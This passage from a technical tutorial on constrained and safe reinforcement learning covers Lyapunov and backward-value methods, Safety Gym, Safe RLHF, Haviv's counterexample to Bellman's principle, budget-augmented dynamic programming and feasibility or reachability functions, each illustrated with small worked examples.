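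To construct ℓ, they spread the baseline's unused budget over time as an extra cost. With discounting, the allowance is (1 − γ)(d − V_c) per step, as in the sequel *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019). For the courier with "always slow" as the baseline, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Then ℓ(N) = 0.9 and ℓ(R) = 1 + 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, and the inequality at N becomes

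0.81 + 0.18p ≤ 0.9,

so p can be at most 0.5. Using the new policy as the next baseline raises p to 0.545 and then to 0.549, and the courier stays within budget throughout.

With exact values, this procedure never exceeds the budget or reduces reward. Chow and colleagues prove that a version of ℓ allows the optimal policy only if the baseline is already close enough to it, which is hard to check in advance. They compared learning algorithms based on this method with Lagrangian algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles. The Lyapunov agents started from a random policy, so they were unsafe at first, but once they found a safe policy, all later ones were safe too. The Lagrangian agents exceeded the budget more often during training and often collected less reward.

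Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, instead estimate how much cost the agent has already incurred. Their backward value B(s) is the expected cost so far, given that the agent is now in s, and it obeys a Bellman equation that runs backwards in time:

B(s) = c(s) + E[ B(previous state) | now in s ].

The agent can learn B from the same runs as its other values. The limit at each state is then

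B(s) + Q_c(s, a) − c(s) ≤ d,

where Q_c(s, a) is the expected cost from now on after action a. The current cost appears in both B and Q_c, so the formula subtracts it once.

For continuous actions, the correction has a simple formula and needs no linear program. Suppose the budget is 20, B is 12, Q_c is 11 and the current cost is 1. The expected total is 12 + 11 − 1 = 22, which exceeds the budget by 2. If the predicted cost rises by 4 per unit of a one-dimensional action, reducing the action by 0.5 brings the total back to 20. With several dimensions, the agent moves the action the shortest distance that removes the predicted excess. However, B is an average over all the ways of reaching s, so the agent gets the same limit at s whether its cost so far was high or low.

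The formal guarantee again requires tiny updates. In each state, the total variation distance between successive policies must be at most (d − V_c)/(2c_max T²), where d is the budget, V_c is the current policy's expected cost, c_max is the largest cost per step and T is the number of steps. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. In Satija and colleagues' grid experiment, c_max was 10, T was 200 and the budget was 20. Even a policy with no expected cost could move only 0.0025% of its probability per update, and a policy that used the whole budget could not change.

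The practical version takes larger steps. It generally kept closer to the budget than the Lyapunov method and earned somewhat less reward on the grid. With PPO, it failed on one task, in which a simulated point had to circle inside a narrow region. Some runs on this task ended in states from which the agent could not recover, while others produced good policies within budget.

### Safety Gym and what its scores measure

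Researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on common tasks. A simulated robot moves around an open arena for 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The agent earns a small reward for moving towards a goal and a larger one for completing it, and then a new goal appears at random. Touching a hazard adds cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, and hazards often lie on the way to the goal. If each step in contact adds a cost of 1, a cost limit of 25 allows contact on 2.5% of steps.

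Achiam and colleagues found that CPO enforced limits better than TRPO with a learned multiplier. But Stooke and colleagues report that in the first comparison on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. Achiam co-wrote the CPO paper, the benchmark and the PID paper, so this reversal did not come from a rival group. In 2020, PID control achieved high rewards with fewer violations than the earlier Lagrangian methods.

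The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular benchmarks in the field and lists several related suites. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then proposed a unified benchmark. Rankings of methods from 2017 to 2023 are best treated as historical, because implementation details such as the multiplier's step size can change the order.

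A score also depends on when the experimenter measures cost. Suppose the budget is 25. One agent has a cost of 45 for its first 100 rounds and 25 for the next 900, while another stays at 25 until the last round, when its cost is 26. Only the first agent's final policy meets the budget, but over training the first agent exceeds the budget by a total of 2,000 and the second by 1. Stooke and colleagues report both the final reward and this sum of positive excesses, a form of strong regret.

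The sum matters most when the agent learns on real equipment. But Satija and colleagues point out that an agent without prior knowledge cannot be completely safe while it explores. On some tasks, their agents and the methods they compared against exceeded the budget early in training.

### A language-model example: Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. A single score for each response must combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead uses one learned model to score helpfulness, which is the reward, and another to score harmfulness, which is the cost. The budget limits the average cost over prompts. Both scores arrive after the last token. An additional term discourages the language model from moving too far from its original version.

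*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from human judgements of which response in a pair is safer and whether each response is safe or unsafe. Training pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

The optimisation uses PPO-Lagrangian, with the same division by 1 + λ that Stooke and colleagues use. The algorithm updates λ from a moving average of recent costs. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that training Alpaca-7B this way shifted the costs of its responses to adversarial prompts downwards. A learned cost model assigned those costs, so they are only as reliable as its estimates of harm.

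Negative costs also weaken the constraint. If 90% of responses score −2 and 10% score +10, the average cost is −0.8, so the model meets a budget of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

Later work changes both the constraint and the way it is enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images and updates the logarithm of λ to keep the multiplier positive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response. According to the same paper, HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, while RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

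### Diagnosing a training run

Several common failures look alike if one plots only average reward and average cost.

- Cost oscillates around the budget. Plot λ on the same axis. If its peaks come about a quarter of a cycle after the peaks in cost, the multiplier is probably responding too late, for the reasons that also make dual descent oscillate. Add a proportional term before raising the multiplier's step size, because a large step size can reduce reward. If λ barely moves, look elsewhere: in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the logs showed that the multiplier had a negligible effect.

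- The multiplier keeps growing. Train a separate agent to minimise cost alone. If it cannot meet the budget either, the budget may be infeasible, or the network or training method may be inadequate. If it can, check whether the multiplier is moving faster than the policy can respond. At λ = 99, reward has a weight of only 1% in the rescaled objective, so the main agent may stop learning the task.

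- The cost critic is biased. Compare its predictions with the costs of fresh runs from the same states. Check the units too: a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of only 2.5 at γ = 0.99, so comparing that value with a budget of 25 would make the limit ten times too loose. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their advantage estimator greatly overestimated the cost gradient and caused unsafe steps. Relying less on costs far in the future fixed this for the more complex robots.

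- The average is within budget but some runs are very bad. If 90 runs cost 10 each and 10 runs cost 150 each, the average is 24, which satisfies a budget of 25. Plot the full distribution and report the proportion of runs over budget. To control the worst runs directly, *TRC* (2023) uses conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst given share of runs, which is 150 for the worst tenth here. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean and standard deviation. To guarantee that at most 10% of runs reach the budget, for example, the mean must be at least three standard deviations below it.

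## Why Bellman's principle fails under a budget, and how to restore it

According to Bellman's principle, an optimal policy is also optimal for the rest of the task from every state it reaches. Value iteration depends on this because it ignores how the system reached a state. Under a budget, that history matters because what a policy may still spend depends on where it started, what it has already spent, and sometimes what would have happened under other random outcomes. Adding the remaining budget to the state restores a Bellman equation, but the enlarged problem can be much harder to solve.

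### Haviv's counterexample

The standard counterexample comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Chong, Miller and Adaska reproduce it in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) as follows. The system starts in state x. It moves to chain 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to state y, where the controller makes the only decision. A chain is a group of states that the system never leaves once it enters. Each chain contains some bad states, and the expected long-run proportion of time in bad states may be at most 0.125.

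| Chain | How the system gets there | Reward per step | Time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance from x | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | action a at y | $10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) give the same frequencies in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision*, but their version minimises costs of 20 and 10 instead of maximising rewards of $10 and $20.

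From x, choosing a at y gives a bad-state frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, exactly the limit. Choosing b raises it to 0.15, so the controller must always choose a. But a controller that starts at y can choose b, which gives twice the reward and has a bad-state frequency of 0.1, within the limit. The optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal from y, even though it reaches y half the time.

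This can happen only when there is a limit, because switching to the better choice at y can then make the whole policy infeasible from x. Without a limit, the switch would also raise the total from x, so the optimal policy from x would already include it.

For long-run averages, the conflict can arise only if there are several chains that cannot reach one another, since otherwise the starting state does not affect the average. With discounted costs, it arises even for the courier, because the policy that is optimal starting from N exceeds the budget starting from R.

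### A different limit at each state

Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the limit at y. Half of all runs end in chain 1, which uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the limit whatever the controller does. That leaves 0.025 for runs through y. These are half of all runs, so the limit at y is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. In their terms, the system has spent 0.075 of the original 0.125 on the way from x to y. In general,

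limit at y = (d − P(not reaching y) × expected cost if the system does not reach y) / P(reaching y).

Action a is optimal at y under this new limit. If another policy earned more from y with a bad-state frequency of at most 0.05, the controller could switch to it on reaching y, keep the bad-state frequency from x within 0.125, and earn more from x as well.

Chong and colleagues derive the result from a general theorem instead, but Haviv's example does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the long-run average of reward minus multiplier times cost to be the same in every chain that the optimal policy can reach. Chains 1 and 2 have the same average only at a multiplier of about −67, but the theorem requires a nonnegative multiplier. The replacement argument above doesn't need equal averages, so the limit of 0.05 is still correct.

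### Should past risks restrict present choices?

Haviv would probably not have accepted this repair. At y, the controller knows that the system will never enter chain 1, yet the bad states of chain 1 are the only reason for rejecting b. Chong and colleagues connect his complaint to time consistency, the requirement that a plan made at the start should not need revising later. In Alexander Shapiro's version, decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

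A changing limit can also become absurdly loose. In an example that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save", a person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or not. The expected proportion of time spent broke may be at most 0.3. Losers who buy the yacht are broke 40% of the time, so they must not buy it. Without the yacht they are broke 20% of the time, which leaves part of the limit unused. Winners are rare, so each can use a great deal of it:

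limit after winning = (0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε)) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

At ε = 1/8 this limit reaches 1, so the winner is allowed to be broke all the time simply because winning was unlikely. Chong and colleagues give a threshold of 1/11, which is stricter than necessary.

Limits on other measures of risk can even make a decision-maker waste money deliberately. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the decision-maker can meet it only by spending 20 in the second stage whenever the first stage cost nothing. Every run then costs 20, so the variance is zero.

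Haviv's remedy is to require that every sample path, or run, meet the limit with probability 1. A policy then meets the limit from x exactly when it meets the same limit from every state it can reach, so the limit never changes. For example, a lottery winner could not squander the money if that meant being broke more than 30% of the time. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* proves that if any policy meets such a limit on long-run average cost, stationary policies can meet it with rewards arbitrarily close to the best. But in Haviv's example no policy meets the limit on every run, because half of all runs end in chain 1 with a frequency of 0.2.

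Chong and colleagues therefore recommend constraining only what a decision can affect. The controller cannot influence chain 1, so the limit should apply only to chains 2 and 3, which makes b the right choice from both x and y. This is reasonable if the limit is used to evaluate the controller's decisions, but not if it is meant to cap total harm, because choosing b puts the system in bad states 15% of the time on average.

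Misra and colleagues object that safety guarantees should not change with past outcomes. They keep the same limit in every state and give each state its own multiplier. However, a limit of 0.125 at both x and y does not remove the conflict in Haviv's example. If the limit at x governs the choice at y, a is the only option; otherwise, b is better.

Applying the same limit in every state can also prevent learning from converging. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) study deterministic policies that, in each state, choose the best action whose failure probability is at most θ. In their example, an agent can go left, towards a nearby failure state, or right, towards a more distant goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers the shorter run to the left. Suppose each move goes in the chosen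 direction with probability 0.6. Going left once and right on every later visit then fails with probability 0.75, while always going left fails with probability 0.79. If θ = 0.77, an agent whose policy is to go right will switch to going left, because a single move to the left is within the limit. But always going left exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats. The Bellman operator for this problem has no fixed point.

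*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) defines time consistency so that the limit can change. It treats the remaining limit, along with the state, as part of the starting conditions. A plan is time consistent if, at every later time, the rest of the plan is optimal for every state and every remaining limit.

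By this definition, a policy computed for one fixed multiplier is not time consistent, because the right multiplier depends on the initial state and limit. In Haviv's example, when the controller starts at x, the multiplier must be at least 200 to make a as attractive as b. A controller who starts at y with a limit of 0.125 can choose b and stay strictly below the limit, so the multiplier there is 0.

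### Tracking the budget on every run

Carrying the remaining budget in the state is simplest when the total discounted cost must stay within d on every run. Let b be the budget remaining at the current step. Paying a cost c leaves b − c. Seen from now, costs from the next step onward carry a factor γ, so in the next step's units the budget is

b′ = (b − c)/γ.

The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, (b − c(s, a))/γ) ],

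where the maximum covers only actions after which the agent can still keep every possible run within budget. If there are none, V(s, b) is −∞. This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP whose state is the pair (s, b). Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, recast the discounted problem as a standard MDP and used dynamic programming to solve it, with a controlled queue as an example.

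Suppose the courier starts in N with b = 0.9. Riding fast uses none of the budget immediately, so b rises to 0.9/0.9 = 1 at the next step. If the motorcycle has broken down, the repair uses the whole budget and b falls to 0. From then on the courier must ride slowly, because dividing 0 by 0.9 leaves 0.

If the motorcycle does not break down, the courier has a budget of 1 in N and can ride fast again. The table shows a run in which the motorcycle breaks down on the second fast ride.

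| Step | State | Budget b | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | 0.90 | The courier rides fast without a breakdown |
| 1 | N | 1.00 | The courier rides fast and the motorcycle breaks down |
| 2 | R | 1.11 | The repair costs 1 |
| 3 | N | 0.12 | The courier has to ride slowly |
| 22 | N | 0.91 | The courier can afford to ride fast again |

The budget grows during the slow stretch because the discount makes later repairs count for less. After nineteen slow rides, it can cover another breakdown. The best policy is to ride fast whenever b is at least 0.9. Solving the equation numerically gives a value of about 13.8, compared with 12.93 for riding fast only until the first repair. If only the expected cost is limited, the courier can achieve 14.1, so guaranteeing that every run stays within budget lowers the reward by only about 0.3.

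### The least budget each action needs

To know which actions are affordable, the agent needs the least budget k(s, a) with which it can take action a in state s and still keep every run within the limit. This budget must cover the current cost and the worst next state, assuming that the agent then chooses the action with the smallest requirement:

k(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ max_s′ min_a′ k(s′, a′).

The maximum covers every next state with positive probability. For the courier, riding slowly needs k = 0, because it has zero cost and leads back to N. Waiting in repair needs 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Riding fast can lead to N or R, so it needs 0.9 × max(0, 1) = 0.9, which is why the courier's starting budget was just enough for it. Any breakdown probability above zero gives the same result.

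With γ below 1, the right-hand side is a contraction and the equation has one bounded solution. Castellano and colleagues study tasks that eventually end, without discounting, in which each step does either one unit of damage or none. Their equation is

k(s, a) = max_s′ [ D(s, a, s′) + min_a′ k(s′, a′) ],

where D is 1 if damage is possible on the move to s′ and 0 otherwise. Without the discount there are many solutions, because adding the same whole number to every k gives another. Counting each of the courier's repairs as one unit, the values 0 for slow, 1 for fast and 1 for waiting satisfy the equation, but so do 5, 6 and 6.

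Castellano and colleagues prove that the true minimal budget is the smallest fixed point, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side from k = 0 converges to it. This operator preserves order, so raising some values of k never lowers a result. Values that start at zero therefore never exceed the true minimum. They also cannot converge to anything lower, because an agent that always took the action with the smallest limiting value would suffer no more damage than that value. If no finite budget is enough, the values grow without bound.

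Once k is known, the agent excludes any action whose k(s, a) exceeds the remaining budget. Castellano and colleagues prove that, among policies that depend only on the current state and remaining budget, those that follow this rule are exactly the feasible ones. The search for a reward-maximizing policy can then leave out every state where the rule excludes all actions.

The minimal budget takes relatively few samples to learn, since the agent needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has probability at least μ, a sufficient number of samples for each state-action pair is

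(1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of missing an outcome. For two states, two actions, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this is 37. But if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the number is about 7.4 million, and rare outcomes are often the most dangerous ones.

Castellano and colleagues compare this limit with one on expected damage in a simple task. At each step, the agent either goes left, which gives one unit of reward and one of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. With a strict limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, it goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies have an expected reward of 5, but under the second, about a third of episodes have more than five units of damage.

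### Dividing an expected budget

For a limit on expected cost, the remaining budget need not be the same in every next state. The agent can give more to some and less to others, provided the average is right. It therefore chooses an action a and also a budget b′(s′) for each possible next state:

V(s, b) = max over a and b′ of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′(s′)) ]

subject to c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

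Each b′(s′) must be at least the minimum expected cost from s′. If every b′(s′) equals (b − c)/γ, the condition holds with equality. The rule for every run is therefore the special case in which the agent cannot shift budget between outcomes. If the policy is stochastic, the agent chooses a separate division of the budget for each action, and the condition applies to the average over actions.

Haviv's example has no discounting and no immediate cost, so the budgets for chain 1 and y must average 0.125. Chain 1 requires 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for y, the limit Chong and colleagues found.

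The optimal division of the courier's budget explains why the best policy under an expected budget needs no memory. It gives N a budget of 0.9 and R a budget of 1.81. A repair uses 1, and the remaining 0.81 becomes 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 when the courier returns to N. So the courier always has the same budget in N and can always ride fast 55% of the time. If the limit applies to every run instead, a breakdown leaves less budget for later because other runs cannot make up for it.

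Chow and Pavone prove an equation of this type for fixed-length tasks with deterministic policies and a broad class of risk measures that includes the expectation. They test it on "squander or save", with a 10% chance of winning and a limit of 0.3 on the expected probability of bankruptcy.

| Outcome | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | squander | 50 | 1 |
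| win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| lose | squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| lose | save | 10 | 0.2 |

They report that the best plan is to save in both cases, for an expected satisfaction of 12, but their own equation gives 14. It allows a budget of 1 after winning and 0.2 after losing, because the average, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, is within the limit. The winner can then squander everything. So the equation makes the plan time consistent but does not remove Haviv's objection to it. Anyone who finds the winner's behaviour unacceptable needs a different constraint.

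Carpentier and colleagues reach an equivalent equation for undiscounted problems by adding a second state variable z, which starts at the permitted expected cost. At each step the agent chooses how z changes in each outcome, and the average change must be zero. At the end, the actual cost must be at most z in every outcome. In their example, a dam operator sells electricity over 12 periods and must finish with enough water with probability 0.9. Here z can be read as the permitted probability of finishing with too little water. It starts at 0.1 and has to reach 1 in any outcome where the dam finishes short, so it must fall in others.

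An earlier formulation used the probability distribution of the state as the state variable. It was also time consistent, but the variable had infinitely many dimensions, so dynamic programming was usually impractical. Using z instead adds only one dimension to the state for each constraint.

### What the extra dimensions cost

Each constraint still adds a dimension to the state space, which multiplies the number of states by 100 if the budget has 100 levels. A model with 10,000 states and three such budgets grows to 10¹⁰ states. With discounting, b needs a grid even if every cost is 0 or 1, because dividing by γ keeps producing new values of b. If the limit applies to every run, rounding b down to the grid is safe because a policy that works with a smaller budget also works with a larger one, but the rounding may lose some reward.

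With an expected budget, the agent must also choose how to divide the budget among the possible next states. With 10 next states and 100 budget levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations for a single action, although the condition on the average excludes many. Stochastic policies make V concave in b, so standard optimisation methods can find the best division without trying every combination. Misra and colleagues reject the approach partly because finding the feasible choices at every step takes more computation as actions, states and constraints are added.

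For a known model with a fixed starting distribution and limits only on expected cost, the linear program gives an optimal stationary policy without adding the budget to the state. The state has to include the budget when the limit applies to every run, or when a designer wants a plan that remains optimal for any remaining budget. A budget of zero with nonnegative costs is an exception, because the remaining budget b stays at 0 as long as the agent is safe. To stay safe at every step, the agent therefore only needs to know which state-action pairs have a minimal budget of zero, and does not need to track the budget.

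## Computing which states can be kept safe

To stay safe at every step, an agent has to know which actions will leave it able to stay safe afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 39 metres away, it has not yet violated any constraint, but even under full braking it will hit the wall about 3.4 seconds later. A controller that checks only whether the current state violates a constraint would let the car get this close.

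### Safe states and feasible states

A state is safe if it satisfies the constraint now, h(s) ≤ 0. It is feasible if some policy satisfies the constraint now and at every later step. At 39 metres, the car's state is safe but not feasible. The value h(s), called the margin, measures how much room is left when it is negative, such as the distance to the wall, and how bad the violation is when it is positive.

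A delivery van on an icy road gives a smaller example, with four states.

| State | Margin h | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | −2 | stay | 0 | depot |
| Depot | −2 | depart | 1 | road |
| Road | −1 | return | 0 | depot |
| Road | −1 | continue | 3 | ice |
| Ice | −1 | slide | 5 | cliff |
| Cliff | +1 | none | 0 | cliff |

Every move is deterministic, and γ = 0.9. The cliff is the only state that violates the constraint, and the van can never leave it. Rewards rise toward the cliff, so an agent that ignored the constraint would drive over the edge. The ice is safe but infeasible, because its only exit leads to the cliff. The road is feasible, because the van can return from it to the depot. The maximum feasible region S*, the set of all feasible states, therefore consists of the depot and the road.

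The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy stays safe forever, and it may be smaller than S*. If a policy keeps the van at the depot but continues when the van is on the road, its feasible region contains only the depot. If the policy also departs from the depot, its region is empty. For both policies that return from the road, the region is all of S*.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the final policy's region to be S*, and maximise reward only among policies that meet this requirement. At least one always exists, because every feasible state has an action that leads to another feasible state (otherwise a violation would be unavoidable), and a policy that always picks such an action never leaves S*. The requirement makes the policy safe from every state where safety is possible, but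 it also rules out some policies that would never cause harm from the actual starting state, such as the one where the van stays at the depot but would continue if it were on the road.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Many controllers plan ahead and check the constraint for a fixed number of steps. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study when this is enough. They call a state initially feasible if some plan from it passes the check. A state is endlessly feasible if it and every later state are initially feasible, whichever passing plans the controller follows.

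If the van checks one step ahead, the depot and the road are initially feasible. But the check also permits the move from the road to the ice, where no plan passes the check, so neither the depot nor the road is endlessly feasible. If the van checks two steps ahead, it has to turn back when it reaches the road, so both states are endlessly feasible. In a simulated braking task, Yang and colleagues ran a controller that planned five steps ahead. It drove until a violation was unavoidable and only then braked as hard as it could.

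A one-step check is enough if it requires the next state to lie in S*, not just to be safe. For a small known model, we can easily find S* by starting with all safe states, deleting every state that has no action leading to a remaining state, and repeating until nothing changes. On the icy road, the first pass deletes the ice and the second deletes nothing. Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states.

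### Feasibility functions and the risky Bellman equation

Deleting states requires a list of all of them. Yang and colleagues instead describe each region by a function, which an agent can compute in the same way as a value. In the 2023 paper, they define a feasibility function F^π of a policy π by two conditions:

- F^π(s) ≤ 0 exactly when π stays safe forever from s.
- F^π is the fixed point of an operator R^π that preserves order (raising F never lowers R^πF) and is a contraction with factor γ.

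The best feasibility function F* is the smallest value of F^π(s) that any policy achieves at each state. It satisfies the risky Bellman equation

F*(s) = min_π (R^π F*)(s).

In the examples below, the right-hand side depends only on the action that π takes in s, so the minimum is over actions.

The right-hand side is again a contraction, because each R^π multiplies the distance between two functions by at most γ and taking a minimum cannot increase that distance. The equation therefore has one solution, F. For any policy π, R^πF is at least F, since F is the minimum of R^πF over all policies. Applying R^π repeatedly to F preserves this inequality and gives a sequence that converges to F^π, so F^π is at least F. The policy that takes the minimising action in every state has R^πF = F, so its feasibility function is F. Hence F = F*, and a single policy attains it in every state. The states with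 F*(s) ≤ 0 are exactly those in S*.

Researchers use three main functions of this kind. In the table, c(s) is 1 if h(s) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of steps to the first violation.

| Function | Value for a policy | Risky Bellman equation | Best values at depot, road, ice, cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted violation count | Σ γᵗ c(s_t) | F*(s) = c(s) + γ min_a F*(s′) | 0, 0, 9, 10 |
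| Decay function | γ^N | F*(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ min_a F*(s′) | 0, 0, 0.9, 1 |
| Worst future margin | max_t h(s_t) | F*(s) = max{h(s), min_a F*(s′)} | −2, −1, 1, 1 |

The violation count is the cost value from the zero-budget case, so it obeys the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. The cliff has a cost of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ice is one step from the cliff, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

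For the decay function, a state that violates the constraint has N = 0 and a value of 1. Any other state is one step further from violation than its successor, so its value is γ times its successor's value. If no violation ever occurs, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. The equation is a contraction because its right-hand side is fixed at 1 in violating states and multiplies the next value by γ everywhere else. In the icy road example, it gives 1 for the cliff and 0.9 for the ice. The road and the depot both have a value of 0 because the van can return from the road to the depot and stay there forever.

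Value iteration for the decay function takes two rounds if it starts from zero. The first round raises the cliff's value to 1 and the second raises the ice's to 0.9, while the feasible states stay at exactly 0. These updates correspond to the deletions in the previous method. If the iteration starts from 1 everywhere, it converges to the same solution, but the depot and the road have a value of 0.9^k after k rounds, so they never reach 0.

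All three functions give the same set S*, but minimising them leads to different actions outside it. When a violation is unavoidable, minimising the decay function delays it as long as possible. Minimising the violation count reduces the discounted time in violation, while minimising the worst margin makes the worst violation as mild as possible. A designer who wants the car to hit the wall as slowly as possible would minimise the worst margin and let h measure the speed of impact.

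### Why the worst margin needs a discount

The worst future margin comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can reach or avoid a given set. Its equation follows from the fact that the worst (largest) margin over all steps is the larger of the current margin and the worst margin from the next step on. In their 2026 tutorial, Yang and colleagues explain that this function makes better use of continuous measurements such as distance than the violation count, which usually works with a yes-or-no signal.

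However, the equation has no discount, so its right-hand side is not a contraction. It also has false solutions. On the icy road, the values 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 satisfy it:

- Depot: max{−2, min(0.5, 0.5)} = 0.5
- Road: max{−1, min(0.5, 1)} = 0.5
- Ice: max{−1, 1} = 1
- Cliff: max{1, 1} = 1

This solution marks all four states as infeasible. The depot and the road get their value of 0.5 only from each other, so any number from −1 to 1 would work if both states had the same value.

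The true solution is the smallest one, as with the undiscounted minimum budgets. Value iteration finds it on the icy road in one round if it starts from the margins h. But a learning agent usually starts from an arbitrary guess, and if that guess is 0.5 at the depot and the road, it already satisfies the equation there, so updates leave it unchanged.

Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted equation in 2019:

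F(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), min_a F(s′)}.

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses it with the signs reversed, so that positive values are safe and the maximum and minimum swap. In the paper, a robot must collect and deliver items in a warehouse. A "violation" can also mean undoing a completed step, such as dropping an item the robot has just picked up. The robot considers only actions whose feasibility value is in the safe range.

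The discounted equation is a contraction by the same argument as the equation for V*, so its solution is unique. The term (1 − γ)h(s) cancels as the reward did there, and taking the maximum with the same number h(s) cannot widen the gap between two guesses. On the icy road, the solution is −2, −1, 0.8 and 1, and each value has the right sign.

### What the discount gets wrong

The signs are not always right. Suppose the margin is −1 at every step until an unavoidable violation of +1, n steps away, and the margin never exceeds +1 afterwards. Write F_n for the discounted value at that distance. Then F_0 = 1 and

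F_n = −(1 − γ) + γ F_{n−1}.

Adding 1 to both sides gives F_n + 1 = γ(F_{n−1} + 1), so

F_n = 2γⁿ − 1.

F_n is negative once γⁿ falls below one half. At γ = 0.9, F_6 is 0.06 and F_7 is −0.04, so violations seven or more steps away look feasible. At γ = 0.99, violations 69 or more steps away look feasible.

Discounting can only lower the solution, because (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, x} is at most max{h, x} for any number x. The discounted region therefore contains every feasible state, and its only possible error is the dangerous one of including infeasible states.

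The scale of h also affects how far ahead the equation can detect a violation. If the ice had a margin of −10 instead of −1, its value would be 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. It would look feasible even though it is one step from the cliff, because the large current margin outweighs the violation that follows. Limiting how negative h can be reduces the problem. With a margin of −0.01 before a violation of +1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the equation detects violations up to 43 steps away. If h is 0 in every safe state and 1 in every violating one, the equation becomes the one for the decay function, and the bias disappears.

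In exact arithmetic, the decay function has no such horizon, because γ^N is positive for every finite N. But a learned approximation cannot distinguish 0 from a very small number, so the designer has to choose a cut-off and treat states with values below it as feasible. A cut-off of 0.1 misses violations more than 21 steps away at γ = 0.9 and more than 229 steps away at γ = 0.99. A lower cut-off catches more distant violations, but approximation errors then make more feasible states look infeasible.

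At ten steps per second, the car from the beginning collides after about 34 steps even under full braking. Suppose the margin is −1 before the collision and +1 after it. At γ = 0.9, both the discounted margin and the decay function with a cut-off of 0.1 wrongly classify the car as feasible. At γ = 0.99, both classify it correctly. Rietz and colleagues note that the discounted solution approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. But a higher discount factor slows convergence. Shrinking the initial error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds of value iteration at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

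### An operator that preserves the region

In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed a discounted equation that keeps the correct region. They build on a value function that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems in continuous time. In discrete time, for the task of avoiding a violation and with the signs used here, the equation is

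F(s) = max{h(s), γ min_a F(s′)}.

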